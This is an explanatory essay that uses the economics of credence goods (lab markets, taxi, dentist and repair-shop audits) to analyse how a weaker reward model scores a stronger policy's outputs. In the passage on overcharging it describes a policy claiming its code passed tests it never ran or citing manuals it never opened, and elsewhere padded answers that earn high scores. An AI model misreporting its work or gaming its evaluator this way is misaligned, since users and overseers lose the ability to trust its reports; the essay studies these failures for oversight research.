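# When a weaker evaluator must score a stronger generator's outputs: what the economics of credence goods says about reward models

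## Reward models, policies and credence goods

A credence good is a good or service whose seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, often even after the purchase. Car repair is the standard example. A mechanic fits new brake shoes during a car's yearly check, and the brakes work. Emons observed in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (1997) that brake shoes changed too early work just as well as shoes that replace faulty ones. The owner is therefore satisfied either way and never learns whether the car needed the repair.

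A similar situation arises in training language models. Developers score a model's outputs with a second model, called a reward model, and adjust the first model so that its outputs earn higher scores. The reward model is often much smaller. Suppose the large model answers a question about a database fault with two pages of diagnosis, code and warnings, and a reward model a thirtieth of its size has to score them. The small model can judge fluency, layout and relevance, but it may not be able to tell whether the diagnosis is right or whether the reader needed the second page. The developers still use its score to train the large model.

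Economists have studied expert sellers and their customers for half a century, using theory, laboratory experiments and field studies in garages and medical practices. They know a fair amount about which kinds of cheating to expect and which institutions reduce them. The analogy with reward models fails in places, but it makes two questions more precise. Which properties of a text can a weaker judge score reliably? And which remedies from expert markets carry over to reward modeling? Here, a "judge" is whatever does the scoring, whether a reward model, a language model with a grading prompt, or a person. A weaker judge is one that is less able at the task than the model whose outputs it scores.

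### How a reward model trains a policy

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a raw language model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. They then collect comparisons between answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to shift the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, toward answers that the reward model scores highly.

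The recipe became canonical with InstructGPT, a 2022 system from OpenAI. For it, Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and showed them between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36, each pair with a chosen and a rejected member. The reward model was itself a language model, with its final layer removed and a single number as its output. Write r(x, y) for the score it gives answer y to prompt x. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model of preference, ties scores to choices:

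P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training minimizes the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This loss is about 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and about 2.13 when it trails by two, so the largest corrections come from pairs that the model ranks incorrectly.

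The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing, so no particular score means "correct". The loss depends on which answer a labeler preferred, not on whether the answer is true. If labelers overlook a certain kind of error, their comparisons contain no information about it.

In the last stage the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an update makes the words of high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used some 31,000 prompts here and no human labels at all, so the reward model was the only evaluator in the loop. They also subtracted a penalty for drift, so that the policy maximized

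r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π is the policy, π₀ the fine-tuned model it started from, and β the weight of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want, and training too hard against an approximation can raise the score while quality falls, a failure known as overoptimization.

Many newer judges are generative reward models, which are language models that write their verdict as text instead of outputting a single number. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares two kinds. One reads a prompt with two answers and writes only "A" or "B"; the other writes out a chain of reasoning before the letter. In the paper's setup, the policy produces two new answers to each prompt, the judge picks one, and an update raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. The judge reads each pair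 in both orders because its verdict can depend on which answer comes first. The generative format is attractive because the judge can use what the underlying language model learned in its original training, including how to reason in words.

### Why the judge is often the weaker party

The most obvious reason to use a weaker judge is that it takes less computing. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT policies with up to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but used only 6-billion-parameter reward models. This saved a lot of computing, and they had also found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. A smaller judge is also faster, which matters because it has to score every answer the policy produces during training. Raychev and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over several attempts made their reasoning judges modestly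 more accurate, but they used a single attempt per reading in policy training because the gain didn't justify the extra computing.

Developers don't have to use a small reward model, and some use one at least as large as the policy it scores. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and used them on a policy of 7 billion. The largest gave the best results on a benchmark of chat quality. Size is also an imperfect guide to ability. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), Gehrmann tested how often a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters picked the translation that human raters had scored higher. On hard English-to-Chinese pairs it was right 86% of the time, against 80% for OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o. From Chinese into English it was right 59% of the time, against 77% for GPT-4o. A small specialist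 can be the stronger judge on one task and the weaker on a similar one, so "weaker" has to refer to ability at the specific task.

More money does not solve this problem for whoever trains the most capable model. They have no more capable model to score its outputs, so they must rely on judges of equal or lesser ability, or on people. But human judges disagree with one another. For example, the contractors who labeled InstructGPT's training data agreed about 73% of the time. Some of that disagreement is surely taste, yet it still leaves a reward model without a consistent judgment to learn. Researchers who study small judges meet the same difficulty when they need a reference to check those judges against. Raychev and colleagues, who work with stories, use a trained model of 32 billion parameters, which they call the gold evaluator. It agreed with the ordering implied by Reddit readers' votes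 on 79% of held-out story pairs, and they describe it as a learned anchor, not an independent measure of good writing.

### Search, experience and credence

How much harm a weaker judge does depends on what it has to assess, and economists distinguish three kinds of quality. Phillip Nelson separated search from experience qualities in 1970 and restated the distinction in *Advertising as Information* (1974). Buyers can determine a search quality by inspection before they buy, as with the style of a dress in Nelson's example. They discover an experience quality, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only by using the product. Darby and Karni added credence qualities in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). As Chiu and Karni explain in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (2020), the customer of a repair shop or a doctor can judge afterwards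 whether the service was sufficient to solve the problem but not whether it was necessary.

Nelson wrote about qualities, while later economists mostly write about goods. His term fits text better because a single answer has search, experience and credence qualities. In a reply that contains a short program, for example, the length is a search quality, because anyone can see whether it keeps to the 200 words the user asked for. Whether the code runs is an experience quality, because the user finds out by running it. Whether the user needed the closing warning about data loss is a credence quality, because a user who heeds it and loses no data still doesn't know whether the danger was real.

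Repeat business keeps sellers of experience goods in check, because a customer who dislikes the tuna buys another brand next time. This check is much weaker when the customer is satisfied for the wrong reason. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that higher quality is always worth more to the buyer of an experience good, whereas extra quality in a credence good adds no value once the quality suffices. A car that needed only a minor adjustment runs no better with a new engine. Similarly, in much technical writing, a further page adds only reading time once the answer has solved the problem.

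Besides the knowledge gap, Chiu and Karni identify a second ingredient of credence goods, the savings from having the same expert diagnose and fix the problem. A policy combines the two tasks completely, producing in one pass both the answer and an implicit diagnosis of how much answer the question requires.

A quality's class also depends on who evaluates it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, note that a patient with medical training may be able to tell whether a proposed treatment is necessary, which shrinks or removes the credence problem. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person's chance of undergoing one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of a doctor or a doctor's relative. By the same logic, whether a caveat is necessary can be a credence quality for a small reward model but evident from the text to a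 better one.

### Three ways to cheat

Undertreatment means giving less than the problem needs, so that it stays unsolved. For example, a garage bills for a repair, but the car still does not run properly. Similarly, a user asks a model why a scheduled job fails every night, the model recommends restarting the server, and the job fails again the next night. Wrong, shallow and incomplete answers are all forms of undertreatment.

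Overtreatment solves the problem but involves more work than necessary, which adds cost without benefit. Dulleck and colleagues give the example of a mechanic who replaces more parts than the repair requires and charges for the extra time and material. The nightly job may have failed because of one misspelled file name. An answer that corrects the name and also adds a retry mechanism, a logging system and four warnings will make the job run, but it will leave the owner with unnecessary code to maintain.

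Overcharging means billing for work that was not done, as when a mechanic charges for a new filter but leaves the old one in place. A policy does the equivalent when it states that its code passed all the tests but ran none, or cites a manual it never opened. Economists often treat overcharging as a mere transfer of money, since the repair itself may have been right, though fear of being overcharged can drive customers away in the long run. A false claim in an answer can do damage that an inflated bill does not, because a reader who believes that the tests passed may skip running them.

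One kind of cheating also displaces another. A mechanic who can bill for a new engine without fitting one has no reason to pay to fit it, so Dulleck and Kerschbamer reason that overtreatment becomes an issue only where the customer can check what work the mechanic did. This explains the old advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk. The part proves that a replacement happened, but it shows whether the replacement was necessary only to an owner who knows what a worn part looks like, and most owners do not.

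### What the buyer can see afterwards

Dulleck and Kerschbamer reduce the situation to a table with two possible problems and two possible treatments. For example, a car that will not start needs either oil or a new engine. A new engine fixes both problems, but oil fixes only the smaller one.

| | The car needs oil | The car needs a new engine |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanic adds oil | Car works (right treatment) | Car does not work (undertreatment) |
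| The mechanic fits a new engine | Car works (overtreatment) | Car works (right treatment) |

In three of the four cells, the car works and its owner is satisfied, but the owner cannot tell which of the three applies. The outcome reveals both what the car needed and what it got only in the top right cell. Overcharging has no cell of its own. It happens when an owner in the top left cell pays the bill for the bottom right one.

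So undertreatment is the only kind of cheating that consumers can detect, and even that is less clear in practice than the table suggests. Emons notes that a wisdom tooth may start to hurt although it was in perfect condition at the last checkup, so a toothache does not prove that the dentist missed something. In a review of later research, Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) add that consumers often cannot verify what type or quality of service they received, even after consumption.

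A reward model is in a worse position than the car owner in one important respect. The owner discovers undertreatment when the car fails to start after the repair, but a reward model that only reads an answer scores it before anyone tries the advice. If the advice fails, the person who finds out is a later user who has no part in the training. Unless something in the training loop runs the code or checks the result, the reward model will have difficulty distinguishing undertreatment, the one case of the four that the car owner can detect, from the other three.

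The word "cheating" can also mislead when applied to a policy. The mechanic in the economists' model diagnoses the car correctly and then decides what to sell. A policy may not have the right answer or any intention to deceive. Updates strengthen whatever earned a high score, and an answer can be shallow because the policy could do no better. The economists' vocabulary can still describe these outcomes, whether or not they were intended.

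In other ways the developer is better off than the car owner. The developer can have a policy respond to the same prompt a hundred times, compare the responses, and then retrain the policy, although this takes more computing power. A wary car owner can refuse a repair or try another garage, but can't compare a hundred mechanics' repairs of the same fault or retrain the mechanic.

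## The 2011 laboratory market: liability worked, verifiability did not

Two rules could protect a car owner who knows nothing about engines. Liability requires the mechanic to do enough work to fix the car. Verifiability lets the owner confirm what work the mechanic did, so the bill has to match it, but the owner still can't tell whether the car needed that work. Dulleck and Kerschbamer showed in 2006 that either rule alone should make sellers honest, provided a few other conditions hold. In 2011 Dulleck and colleagues tested this in a laboratory market with 936 students. Liability worked about as well as the theory predicted, but verifiability made almost no difference.

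### The model

The model turns the car example, with its two problems and two treatments, into a game with four steps.

1. The seller posts a price for the cheap treatment and a price for the expensive one.
2. The customer sees both prices and decides whether to trade. The customer knows that the problem is major with probability h and minor otherwise, but not which of the two it is.
3. If the customer trades, the seller diagnoses the problem, always correctly.
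4. The seller provides one of the two treatments and charges one of the two posted prices.

A treatment that solves the problem is worth v to the customer, and one that doesn't is worth nothing. The customer pays in either case. The seller earns the markup, which is the price charged minus the cost of the treatment provided.

Besides liability and verifiability, Dulleck and Kerschbamer name two conditions. Homogeneity means all customers have the same h and the same v. Commitment means customers go through with treatment by the seller who diagnosed them. This is realistic where diagnosis and repair overlap, since a mechanic who has opened the transmission to look for the fault may as well fix it. If homogeneity fails, a seller without competitors may diagnose some customers honestly and sell the rest the expensive treatment regardless of need. If commitment fails and customers cannot verify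 the treatment, some may pay for two diagnoses.

The model also makes two less prominent assumptions, and both turned out to matter. It assumes that customers know what each treatment costs the seller, and that a seller who earns the same from both treatments provides the one the customer needs.

### Why one rule should be enough

Under liability alone, the customer cannot see which treatment the seller provided, so the seller always charges the higher of the two posted prices. Because the expensive treatment raises the seller's costs but not the price, the seller provides it only when the cheap one would fail. Customers foresee this and pay attention only to the higher price, which is in effect a uniform price for solving the problem. Customers with minor problems subsidize those with major ones, but everyone gets the right treatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the examples of taxis that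 charge a flat fare to the airport and health maintenance organizations, which charge a constant price per member for medical care.

Under verifiability alone, the seller must charge for the treatment actually provided but can still provide the wrong one. A seller who earns a markup of 4 points on the cheap treatment and 2 on the expensive one will always provide the cheap one, leaving customers with major problems untreated for them. If the expensive treatment has the larger markup, the seller will always provide that, and customers with minor problems will pay for more than they need. Only equal markups remove the incentive to choose the wrong treatment.

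Customers know the seller's costs, so they can work out from a price list how the seller will behave, and they will pay more where they expect honest treatment. A seller who wants the highest profit should therefore post equal markups voluntarily. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that garages do something similar when they charge the same hourly rate for every repair.

When both rules apply, liability already prevents undertreatment, so the only remaining condition is that the markup on the expensive treatment not exceed the markup on the cheap one. The fixed starting fee of a taxi ride works roughly this way, because it makes several short rides more attractive to the driver than one long detour. When neither rule applies, the seller always provides the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. Customers foresee that too, and they stay away unless solving the problem is worth a great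 deal to them.

### The predictions in numbers

In the experiment, half of the problems were major (h = 0.5). A solved problem was worth 10 points to the customer, and the two treatments cost the seller 2 and 6 points. Prices had to be whole numbers from 1 to 11. Anyone who didn't trade in a round received 1.6 points, called the outside option, so customers and sellers should refuse any trade they expect to earn them less.

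With neither liability nor verifiability, a customer should expect the seller to provide the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. The cheap treatment works half the time, so it is worth 5 points on average, and the customer should accept only if 5 minus the price is at least 1.6. The highest whole-number price that meets this condition is 3. At that price the seller earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, less than the outside option, so there should be no trade.

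With liability, the customer is certain to get a solution worth 10 and should accept a price of up to 8. The seller's cost is equally likely to be 2 or 6, so a price of 8 leaves the seller with 4 points on average and the customer with 2.

With verifiability, the seller can choose among three kinds of price list.

| Price list | What the seller provides | The most that customers accept | Seller's profit |
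|---|---|---|---|
| Larger markup on the cheap treatment | Always the cheap treatment | 3 for the cheap treatment | 1 |
| Larger markup on the expensive treatment | Always the expensive treatment | 8 for the expensive treatment | 2 |
| Equal markups | What the customer needs | 6 for the cheap, 10 for the expensive | 4 |

The seller should post prices of 6 and 10. The customer then pays 8 points on average and keeps 2, as under liability. Dulleck and colleagues chose the numbers to make the contrast as sharp as possible, with no trade in the unregulated market and complete, honest trade under either rule.

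### What the students did

The students played in groups of eight, with four customers and four sellers who kept the same roles for 16 rounds. They earned 14 euros on average. The software prevented sellers from choosing an insufficient treatment under liability, and automatically charged the price of the chosen treatment under verifiability. After each round, customers learned their own payoff, from which they could tell whether the treatment had worked.

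In the baseline market, the software paired customers with anonymous sellers at random in every round. The economists also varied two market features. With reputation, customers could recognize sellers they had dealt with before and look up their own past results with them. With competition, customers saw the prices of all four sellers and chose one. The two rules and two market features, each present or absent, make 16 conditions. The design became standard in laboratory work on credence goods, and researchers have since had language models play the same game.

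In the table, efficiency is the share of possible gains from trade that participants achieved, where 0% means they earned no more than the outside option. Undertreatment is the share of major problems that received the cheap treatment.

| | Baseline | Reputation | Competition | Reputation and competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither rule:** trade | 45% | 63% | 73% | 85% |
| efficiency | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
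| undertreatment | 53% | 56% | 73% | 64% |
| **Verifiability:** trade | 50% | 60% | 88% | 93% |
| efficiency | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| undertreatment | 60% | 38% | 53% | 36% |
| **Liability:** trade | 82% | 76% | 99% | 98% |
| efficiency | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| **Both rules:** trade | 82% | 76% | 98% | 99% |
| efficiency | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

In the baseline market, liability raised trade from 45% to 82% and efficiency from 18% to 84%. In more than 80% of the price lists that led to a trade, the higher price was exactly 8, as predicted. The software made undertreatment impossible under liability, so the finding is that no other kind of cheating did comparable damage in its place. Sellers overtreated at most 3% of customers with minor problems. They overcharged in 75% of the cases where they could, but this cost customers little because the two posted prices were usually only a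 point or two apart. Customers paid more per treatment than in the unregulated market (7.8 points against 7.1), but their average profit was still higher, at 2.12 points against 1.00.

Under verifiability, customers traded half the time and sellers undertreated 60% of major problems, although there should have been complete trade and no cheating. The undertreatment rate was not significantly different from the 53% in the unregulated market. Customers earned 1.06 points on average and would have done better by never trading. They were slow to learn this. After a treatment that worked, 57% traded in the next round, and 32% still did after an undertreatment. A customer with a minor problem cannot be undertreated, so customers learned nothing about the seller's honesty in many rounds.

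The unregulated market was also a surprise, because theory predicted that no trade would take place in it. About 27% of its sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds, although they would have earned more by cheating and customers couldn't identify the honest sellers. More than a quarter provided the cheap treatment every time.

### Reputation and competition

In theory, reputation should not matter in this game unless customers can also choose their seller. Everyone knew that round 16 was the last. A selfish seller has no reason to be honest in that round, so honesty in round 15 cannot earn any trust for round 16, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

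In the unregulated market, reputation increased trade, and overcharging fell from 88% to 62%. But undertreatment stayed about the same, so customers trusted sellers more without getting better treatment. Sellers' average profit rose from 2.69 to 3.21 points, while customers, if anything, earned less. Reputation seemed more useful when combined with verifiability, where undertreatment was 38% instead of 60%.

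Earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran had found that reputation had much larger effects in a market for experience goods. Their game is the special case of this one in which every problem is major, so the customer notices every undertreatment. When half of the problems are minor, a seller who always provides the cheap treatment satisfies half of the customers, so a dishonest seller's record can look good. Dulleck and colleagues also considered whether reputation was weak because customers knew only their own history with a seller. But publishing sellers' full records does not seem to fix this reliably, judging by the later experiments that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) review in *Credence goods in the literature*.

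Competition lowered prices by about two points and increased trade under every combination of rules, but it neither raised nor lowered cheating overall. In the unregulated market, undertreatment rose from 53% to 73%, though this increase is not statistically significant. Low prices may explain why competition did not make sellers more honest. Customers mostly chose the seller with the lowest price for the expensive treatment, and the average price they accepted fell to 5.73 points, below the seller's cost of 6. At that price, a seller who treated a major problem properly lost money.

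Under liability, competition mainly transferred the gains from sellers to customers. Customers' average profit rose from 2.12 to 4.56 points, while sellers' fell from 3.44 to 1.23, less than they would have earned by not trading. Every market with liability was at least 71% efficient, while the most efficient market without it, which had verifiability, reputation and competition, reached 46%.

Low prices can also weaken reputation. In a later experiment by Mimra and colleagues, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, sellers undertreated and overcharged more when they competed on price than when prices were fixed. A good reputation is worth less to a seller who earns little from each customer, and under price competition customers were more willing to return to a seller who had undertreated them.

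### Why verifiability failed

The immediate cause is that sellers seldom posted the equal-markup price lists on which the theory relies. Under verifiability, only about 4% of the lists had equal markups, and about 95% had a larger markup on the cheap treatment. The most common list, at 38%, charged 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. It looks fair because, if the seller is honest, both sides earn 4 points from a minor problem and 2 from a major one. But when the problem is major, the seller earns 4 points from wrongly providing the cheap treatment and only 2 from providing the right one. The list that the theory predicts, 6 and 10, would leave a customer with a major problem nothing.

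Yet sellers who posted equal markups still overtreated 40% of their customers with minor problems, compared with 5% across all price lists in that market. Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2016), in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, trace this to a failure of the assumption that a seller with nothing to gain either way will do what the customer needs. At prices of 4 and 8, the seller earns 2 points from either treatment, while a customer with a minor problem earns 6 points from the cheap treatment and 2 from the expensive one. A seller who dislikes earning less than the customer can therefore overtreat to make their earnings equal, without giving up any points.

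To test the idea, they ran new sessions with 128 participants in which the software set the prices. The expensive treatment was always priced at 8, while the price of the cheap one varied. A one-point difference in what sellers earned was enough to decide most cases. When the cheap treatment was priced at 3, the expensive one paid the seller one point more, and sellers overtreated 91% of minor problems. At a price of 5, the cheap treatment paid one point more, and sellers undertreated 74% of major problems in one version and 78% in the other. At a price of 4, sellers earned the same either way and should have been honest, but they overtreated 33% and 53% of minor problems in the two versions and undertreated 10% and 24% of major ones.

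A seller's choices at the prices 4 and 8 also suggest a motive. A seller who always provides the right treatment may care about the two sides' total earnings. One who always provides the expensive treatment may care about equal shares, since both sides then earn 2 points whatever the problem. One who always provides the wrong treatment appears to be spiteful. Kerschbamer and colleagues combined these choices with those at the other prices and classified 53 of the 64 sellers. Fewer than a quarter behaved as standard theory assumes. Most cared about either the total or equal shares, and a minority were spiteful. Confusion is an unlikely explanation, because 56 of the 64 sellers responded consistently to price changes over the last 12 rounds.

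Liability depends much less on what sellers feel about their customers. Under liability alone, the customer pays the higher price whatever the seller does, so overtreating costs the seller 4 points without hurting the customer, and even a spiteful seller has no reason to do it. Differences in motive also explain why the unregulated market did better than predicted. The predicted treatment was already the worst possible, so sellers who cared about their customers could only improve on it.

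Customers' reactions probably also contributed, because undertreatment is the only cheating they notice, and it leaves them with a loss. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that people avoid a market where they can see themselves losing, which would keep trade low under verifiability and high under liability.

The lesson about equal markups applies to training a language model even if the model has no feelings about fairness. If a right and a wrong answer receive the same net reward, the reward does not train the policy to prefer the right one.

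The students knew the sellers' costs, which real customers rarely do. *Why Don't People Trust Experts?* (Hilger, 2016) showed that hiding the costs is enough to bring mistreatment back into the model. Suppose an ordinary garage has costs of 2 and 6 for the two treatments, while a garage that specializes in engines has costs of 2 and 4. Prices of 6 and 10 give the ordinary garage equal markups. At the same prices, the specialist earns 4 points on the cheap treatment and 6 on the expensive one, so it gains by replacing every engine. The customer sees identical price lists and cannot tell which garage has a reason to cheat. This is a further reason to doubt that verifiability would do better outside the laboratory, although it does not explain the 2011 result.

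These results changed the economists' practical advice. In 2006, Dulleck and Kerschbamer recommended asking the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. Five years later, with Sutter, they noted the irony that they had found in their own experiment that this kind of check was practically no help.

Verifiability may still be useful when added to liability. *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability* (Li, Ouyang and Zhang, 2023) models a market in which customers don't know whether the seller's cost of fixing a major problem is low or high. With liability alone, some major problems remain unsolved. When customers can also verify the treatment, some minor problems get the expensive treatment, but more major problems get solved, and the gain outweighs the waste. The 2011 experiment could not have shown this benefit, because all its sellers had the same known costs.

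### The limits of liability

The software in the experiment had a record of which treatment each customer needed and blocked anything less. A court ruling or a warranty claim has to be based on the result, which can be misleading. Many diseases have no sufficient treatment, and for others success depends partly on luck. A patient who stays ill may therefore have had the best available care, and a rule that punishes every failure will punish careful doctors along with careless ones.

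Liability can also encourage overtreatment. Sellers in the experiment always knew what the customer needed, but doctors are often unsure of their diagnosis. If patients can sue over too little treatment, an unsure doctor has a reason to provide more. Dulleck and colleagues offer this as one explanation for why overtreatment seems to be the main problem in medicine, although it was rare in their experiment.

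Some failures appear late. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a mechanic who replaces only the gasket of a leaking cooler, which leaks again after a few days. A longer guarantee would cover this case. But the longer the guarantee runs, the more likely the car is to break down for reasons unrelated to the repair, and an owner with full cover has less reason to look after the car. A uniform price has a similar drawback, because someone who pays the same for a minor and a major repair has little incentive to prevent the major one.

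Other failures are impossible to prove. A patient knows whether the pain has gone, but a court can't verify it. The patient could claim that it persists to get compensation, and the doctor could claim that the treatment worked. Dulleck and Kerschbamer think that professional ethics may be a reasonable substitute for liability among individual physicians, but not in profit-seeking institutions. They connect this to complaints that American health maintenance organizations provide cheap treatments when patients need expensive ones. Some of these organizations had sought, and sometimes obtained, legal protection from liability.

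Bester and Dahm (2018), whose model Balafoutas and Kerschbamer summarize, looked for a contract that works when only the customer can observe success. The customer pays a fixed price, and the seller must provide the expensive treatment for free if the customer reports that the cheap one failed. A false report gains the customer nothing, since a solved problem needs no second treatment. The seller bears the cost of a wrong choice, so has a reason to diagnose carefully.

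This contract achieves the ideal outcome in every case only if the customer doesn't mind waiting for the second treatment. If the customer does mind, Bester and Dahm divide the work between two experts, one who diagnoses and one who treats. The customer pays the same total for the cheap treatment whether or not it worked, but a report of failure shifts part of the payment from the expert who diagnosed the problem to the one who treated it. The diagnosing expert therefore loses money for a mistake, and the customer still has nothing to gain from lying about whether the treatment worked.

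## Undercover tests of taxi drivers, dentists and repair shops

The students in the 2011 market knew they were in an experiment. To see what working experts do when they don't know they are being studied, economists run audit studies. They train people to pose as customers with a problem whose right solution the economists already know, and vary a sentence or two of what the customers say. If the treatment or the bill changes with the sentence, the seller must be reacting to what the customer seems to know or care about.

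### Two kinds of ignorance in Athens

A taxi ride in an unfamiliar city is a simple credence good. Undertreatment would mean not reaching the destination, which any passenger would notice. Overtreatment is a detour, and overcharging is a fare higher than the tariff allows for the distance driven. Honest misdiagnosis is rare, since most drivers know the way.

Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013), in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, had undercover passengers take 348 rides on 16 routes through Athens. Three passengers at a time left the same taxi stand for the same destination, a minute or two apart. One spoke Greek and named only the destination. The second, also in Greek, asked whether the driver knew the place and said he didn't know the city. The third said the same in English. Greece has one taxi tariff, so a Greek from another town would probably know the tariff but not the streets, while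 a foreigner would know neither. Each passenger carried a GPS logger, so the economists could measure detours and work out the correct fare.

| Passenger | Seems to know the route | Seems to know the tariff | Detours | Overcharged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Yes | Yes | Short and rare | 6% (both Greek roles) |
| Greek from elsewhere | No | Yes | About twice as long as the local's | 6% (both Greek roles) |
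| Foreigner | No | No | About twice as long as the local's | 23% |

How drivers cheated depended on what the passenger seemed not to know. They took both passengers who seemed unfamiliar with the city on longer detours, with no significant difference between the two. But they inflated the bill much more often for the foreigner, the only one who seemed unable to check it.

The sums were small. Detours cost passengers less than a euro on average, while a padded bill added about three euros, or 25% of the fare. Drivers charged 77% of foreigners correctly, although they would probably never see them again and would have kept all the extra money. They were less honest about the route. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, about 45% of drivers took at least a short detour.

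Foreigners differ from Greeks in more than their knowledge of fares, and some drivers may be more willing to cheat an outsider. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in their survey of credence goods experiments, acknowledge that the design cannot separate this explanation from foreigners' ignorance of fares. The result on detours does not have this problem, because it also holds between two Greek-speaking passengers.

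The economists also varied the passengers' apparent wealth, with a suit and briefcase for some rides and casual clothes and a backpack for others. In a first version of the study, with 174 rides, Balafoutas and colleagues reported that drivers defrauded richer-looking passengers more. They found no such effect with twice as many rides, which is a reason for caution about secondary findings in audits of this size.

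### When someone else pays

A customer who can check a bill may still have no reason to. Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2013) returned to Athens to test this in *Second-degree moral hazard in a real-world credence goods market*. Every passenger now told the driver that they were not from the city and asked for a receipt. Half added that they needed it because their employer would reimburse them.

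Balafoutas reports the results for all 400 rides in *Taking uninformed consumers for a ride* (LSE Business Review, 2017). Drivers overcharged 37% of the passengers who mentioned an employer and 20% of the others. Mentioning an employer raised the average price by 6.7% but did not make the detours longer.

Most of the overcharging was crude. In the first 256 rides, Balafoutas and colleagues counted 74 inflated fares. In 53 of them, the driver added a surcharge that did not apply, typically for the airport, the port or a station. In another 11, the driver used a manipulated meter or charged the night tariff during the day, and in the remaining 10 the driver rounded the fare up.

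The economists offer two reasons why drivers added false charges but did not lengthen the route. A false surcharge uses no fuel, unlike a detour. Passengers on expenses also lose time on a detour but lose nothing when the fare goes up, so they are more likely to object to a detour. If drivers had felt less guilty about cheating a company than a person, the detours should have grown too.

Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter found a much larger effect in computer repair in a 2016 study. According to Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016), undercover customers took computers with the same faulty memory module to 61 Austrian shops, and half of them said they had insurance. Uninsured customers paid about 70 euros on average, and insured ones paid over 80% more. Customers could check whether the computer worked again but not how long the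 technician had spent on it, and much of the extra charge was for hours nobody had worked. Shops also replaced working parts. When the economists later asked 15 shops to explain such differences, most chose the answer that insured customers worry less about costs because a third party pays.

A reward model is like the insured customer in that it can give a long answer a high score while the burden falls on someone else. Users have to read the answer and maintain the code, and the score doesn't account for that work unless the developers build it in.

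### Telling the expert what you know

If sellers exploit customers who seem ignorant, customers might protect themselves by sounding informed. The evidence is mixed, and in one case sounding informed backfired.

A patient can see a filling but can't tell whether the tooth needed it. In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent one man in his twenties to 180 dentists in the canton of Zurich with the same X-ray. He had a spot of superficial decay that had not got through the enamel, and Swiss guidelines say dentists should not fill such spots. Four reference dentists examined him and independently agreed that he needed no filling. Of the 180 dentists, 50 (28%) recommended at least one. Their estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs (about 550 dollars) and ranged from one filling to six, and together they named 13 different teeth.

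In half of the visits, the man mentioned that he had uploaded the X-ray to a website where dentists give free advice and was waiting for a reply. This made almost no difference. Dentists recommended fillings in 24 of these 90 visits (27%), compared with 26 of the other 90 (29%). The threat of a second opinion may have been weak because the online dentists could not take over the treatment. Dentists may also have expected that they could defend their recommendation if the website disagreed.

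The warning may even have raised the cost of the checkup. Gottschalk and colleagues found items the diagnosis did not require on 18 of the 90 bills after the warning and 9 of the 90 without it. A gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so this is only weak evidence.

Telling German computer repair shops that another expert had already seen the machine did not help either. In a 2021 study by Bindra and colleagues, shops that were told this charged no less and were no more likely to repair the machine successfully. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, suggest that a customer on a second visit looks like someone who will accept whatever the shop offers, since a third visit would take more time and money.

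In their own study, also in Germany, the customers brought in a computer with a fault that a shop could fix without spare parts. Some just asked for a repair, while others mentioned a diagnosis they had found online. Those who mentioned a diagnosis paid more on average. In an earlier version, *Credence Goods Markets and the Informational Value of New Media* (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2019), a right diagnosis did not lower the price, and a wrong one more than doubled it.

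A customer's wrong diagnosis probably does harm in two ways. It shows the shop that the customer cannot tell what the computer needs, and it suggests a larger repair that the customer is already prepared to believe in, so the shop does not have to invent a reason for one. Something similar could happen with a language model. Suppose the user whose nightly job fails over a misspelled file name blames the database. If the reward model cannot find the cause either, it may give a high score to an answer that rebuilds the database.

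Sounding informed sometimes protects customers. Gottschalk and colleagues describe two audits by Currie and colleagues, who sent students with flu-like complaints to doctors in Chinese hospitals. When students signaled that they knew about the inappropriate use of antibiotics, the share prescribed them fell from 64% to 39%. The rule against antibiotics for flu is the same for every patient, so a student who knows it can judge the doctor's decision. Similarly, Kerschbamer and Sutter advise taxi passengers to tell the driver which streets to take. A dental patient, however, has no general rule for judging whether a particular shadow on an X-ray needs a filling. So knowledge seems to protect customers when it answers the question the seller is deciding, while a vaguer show of competence does little.

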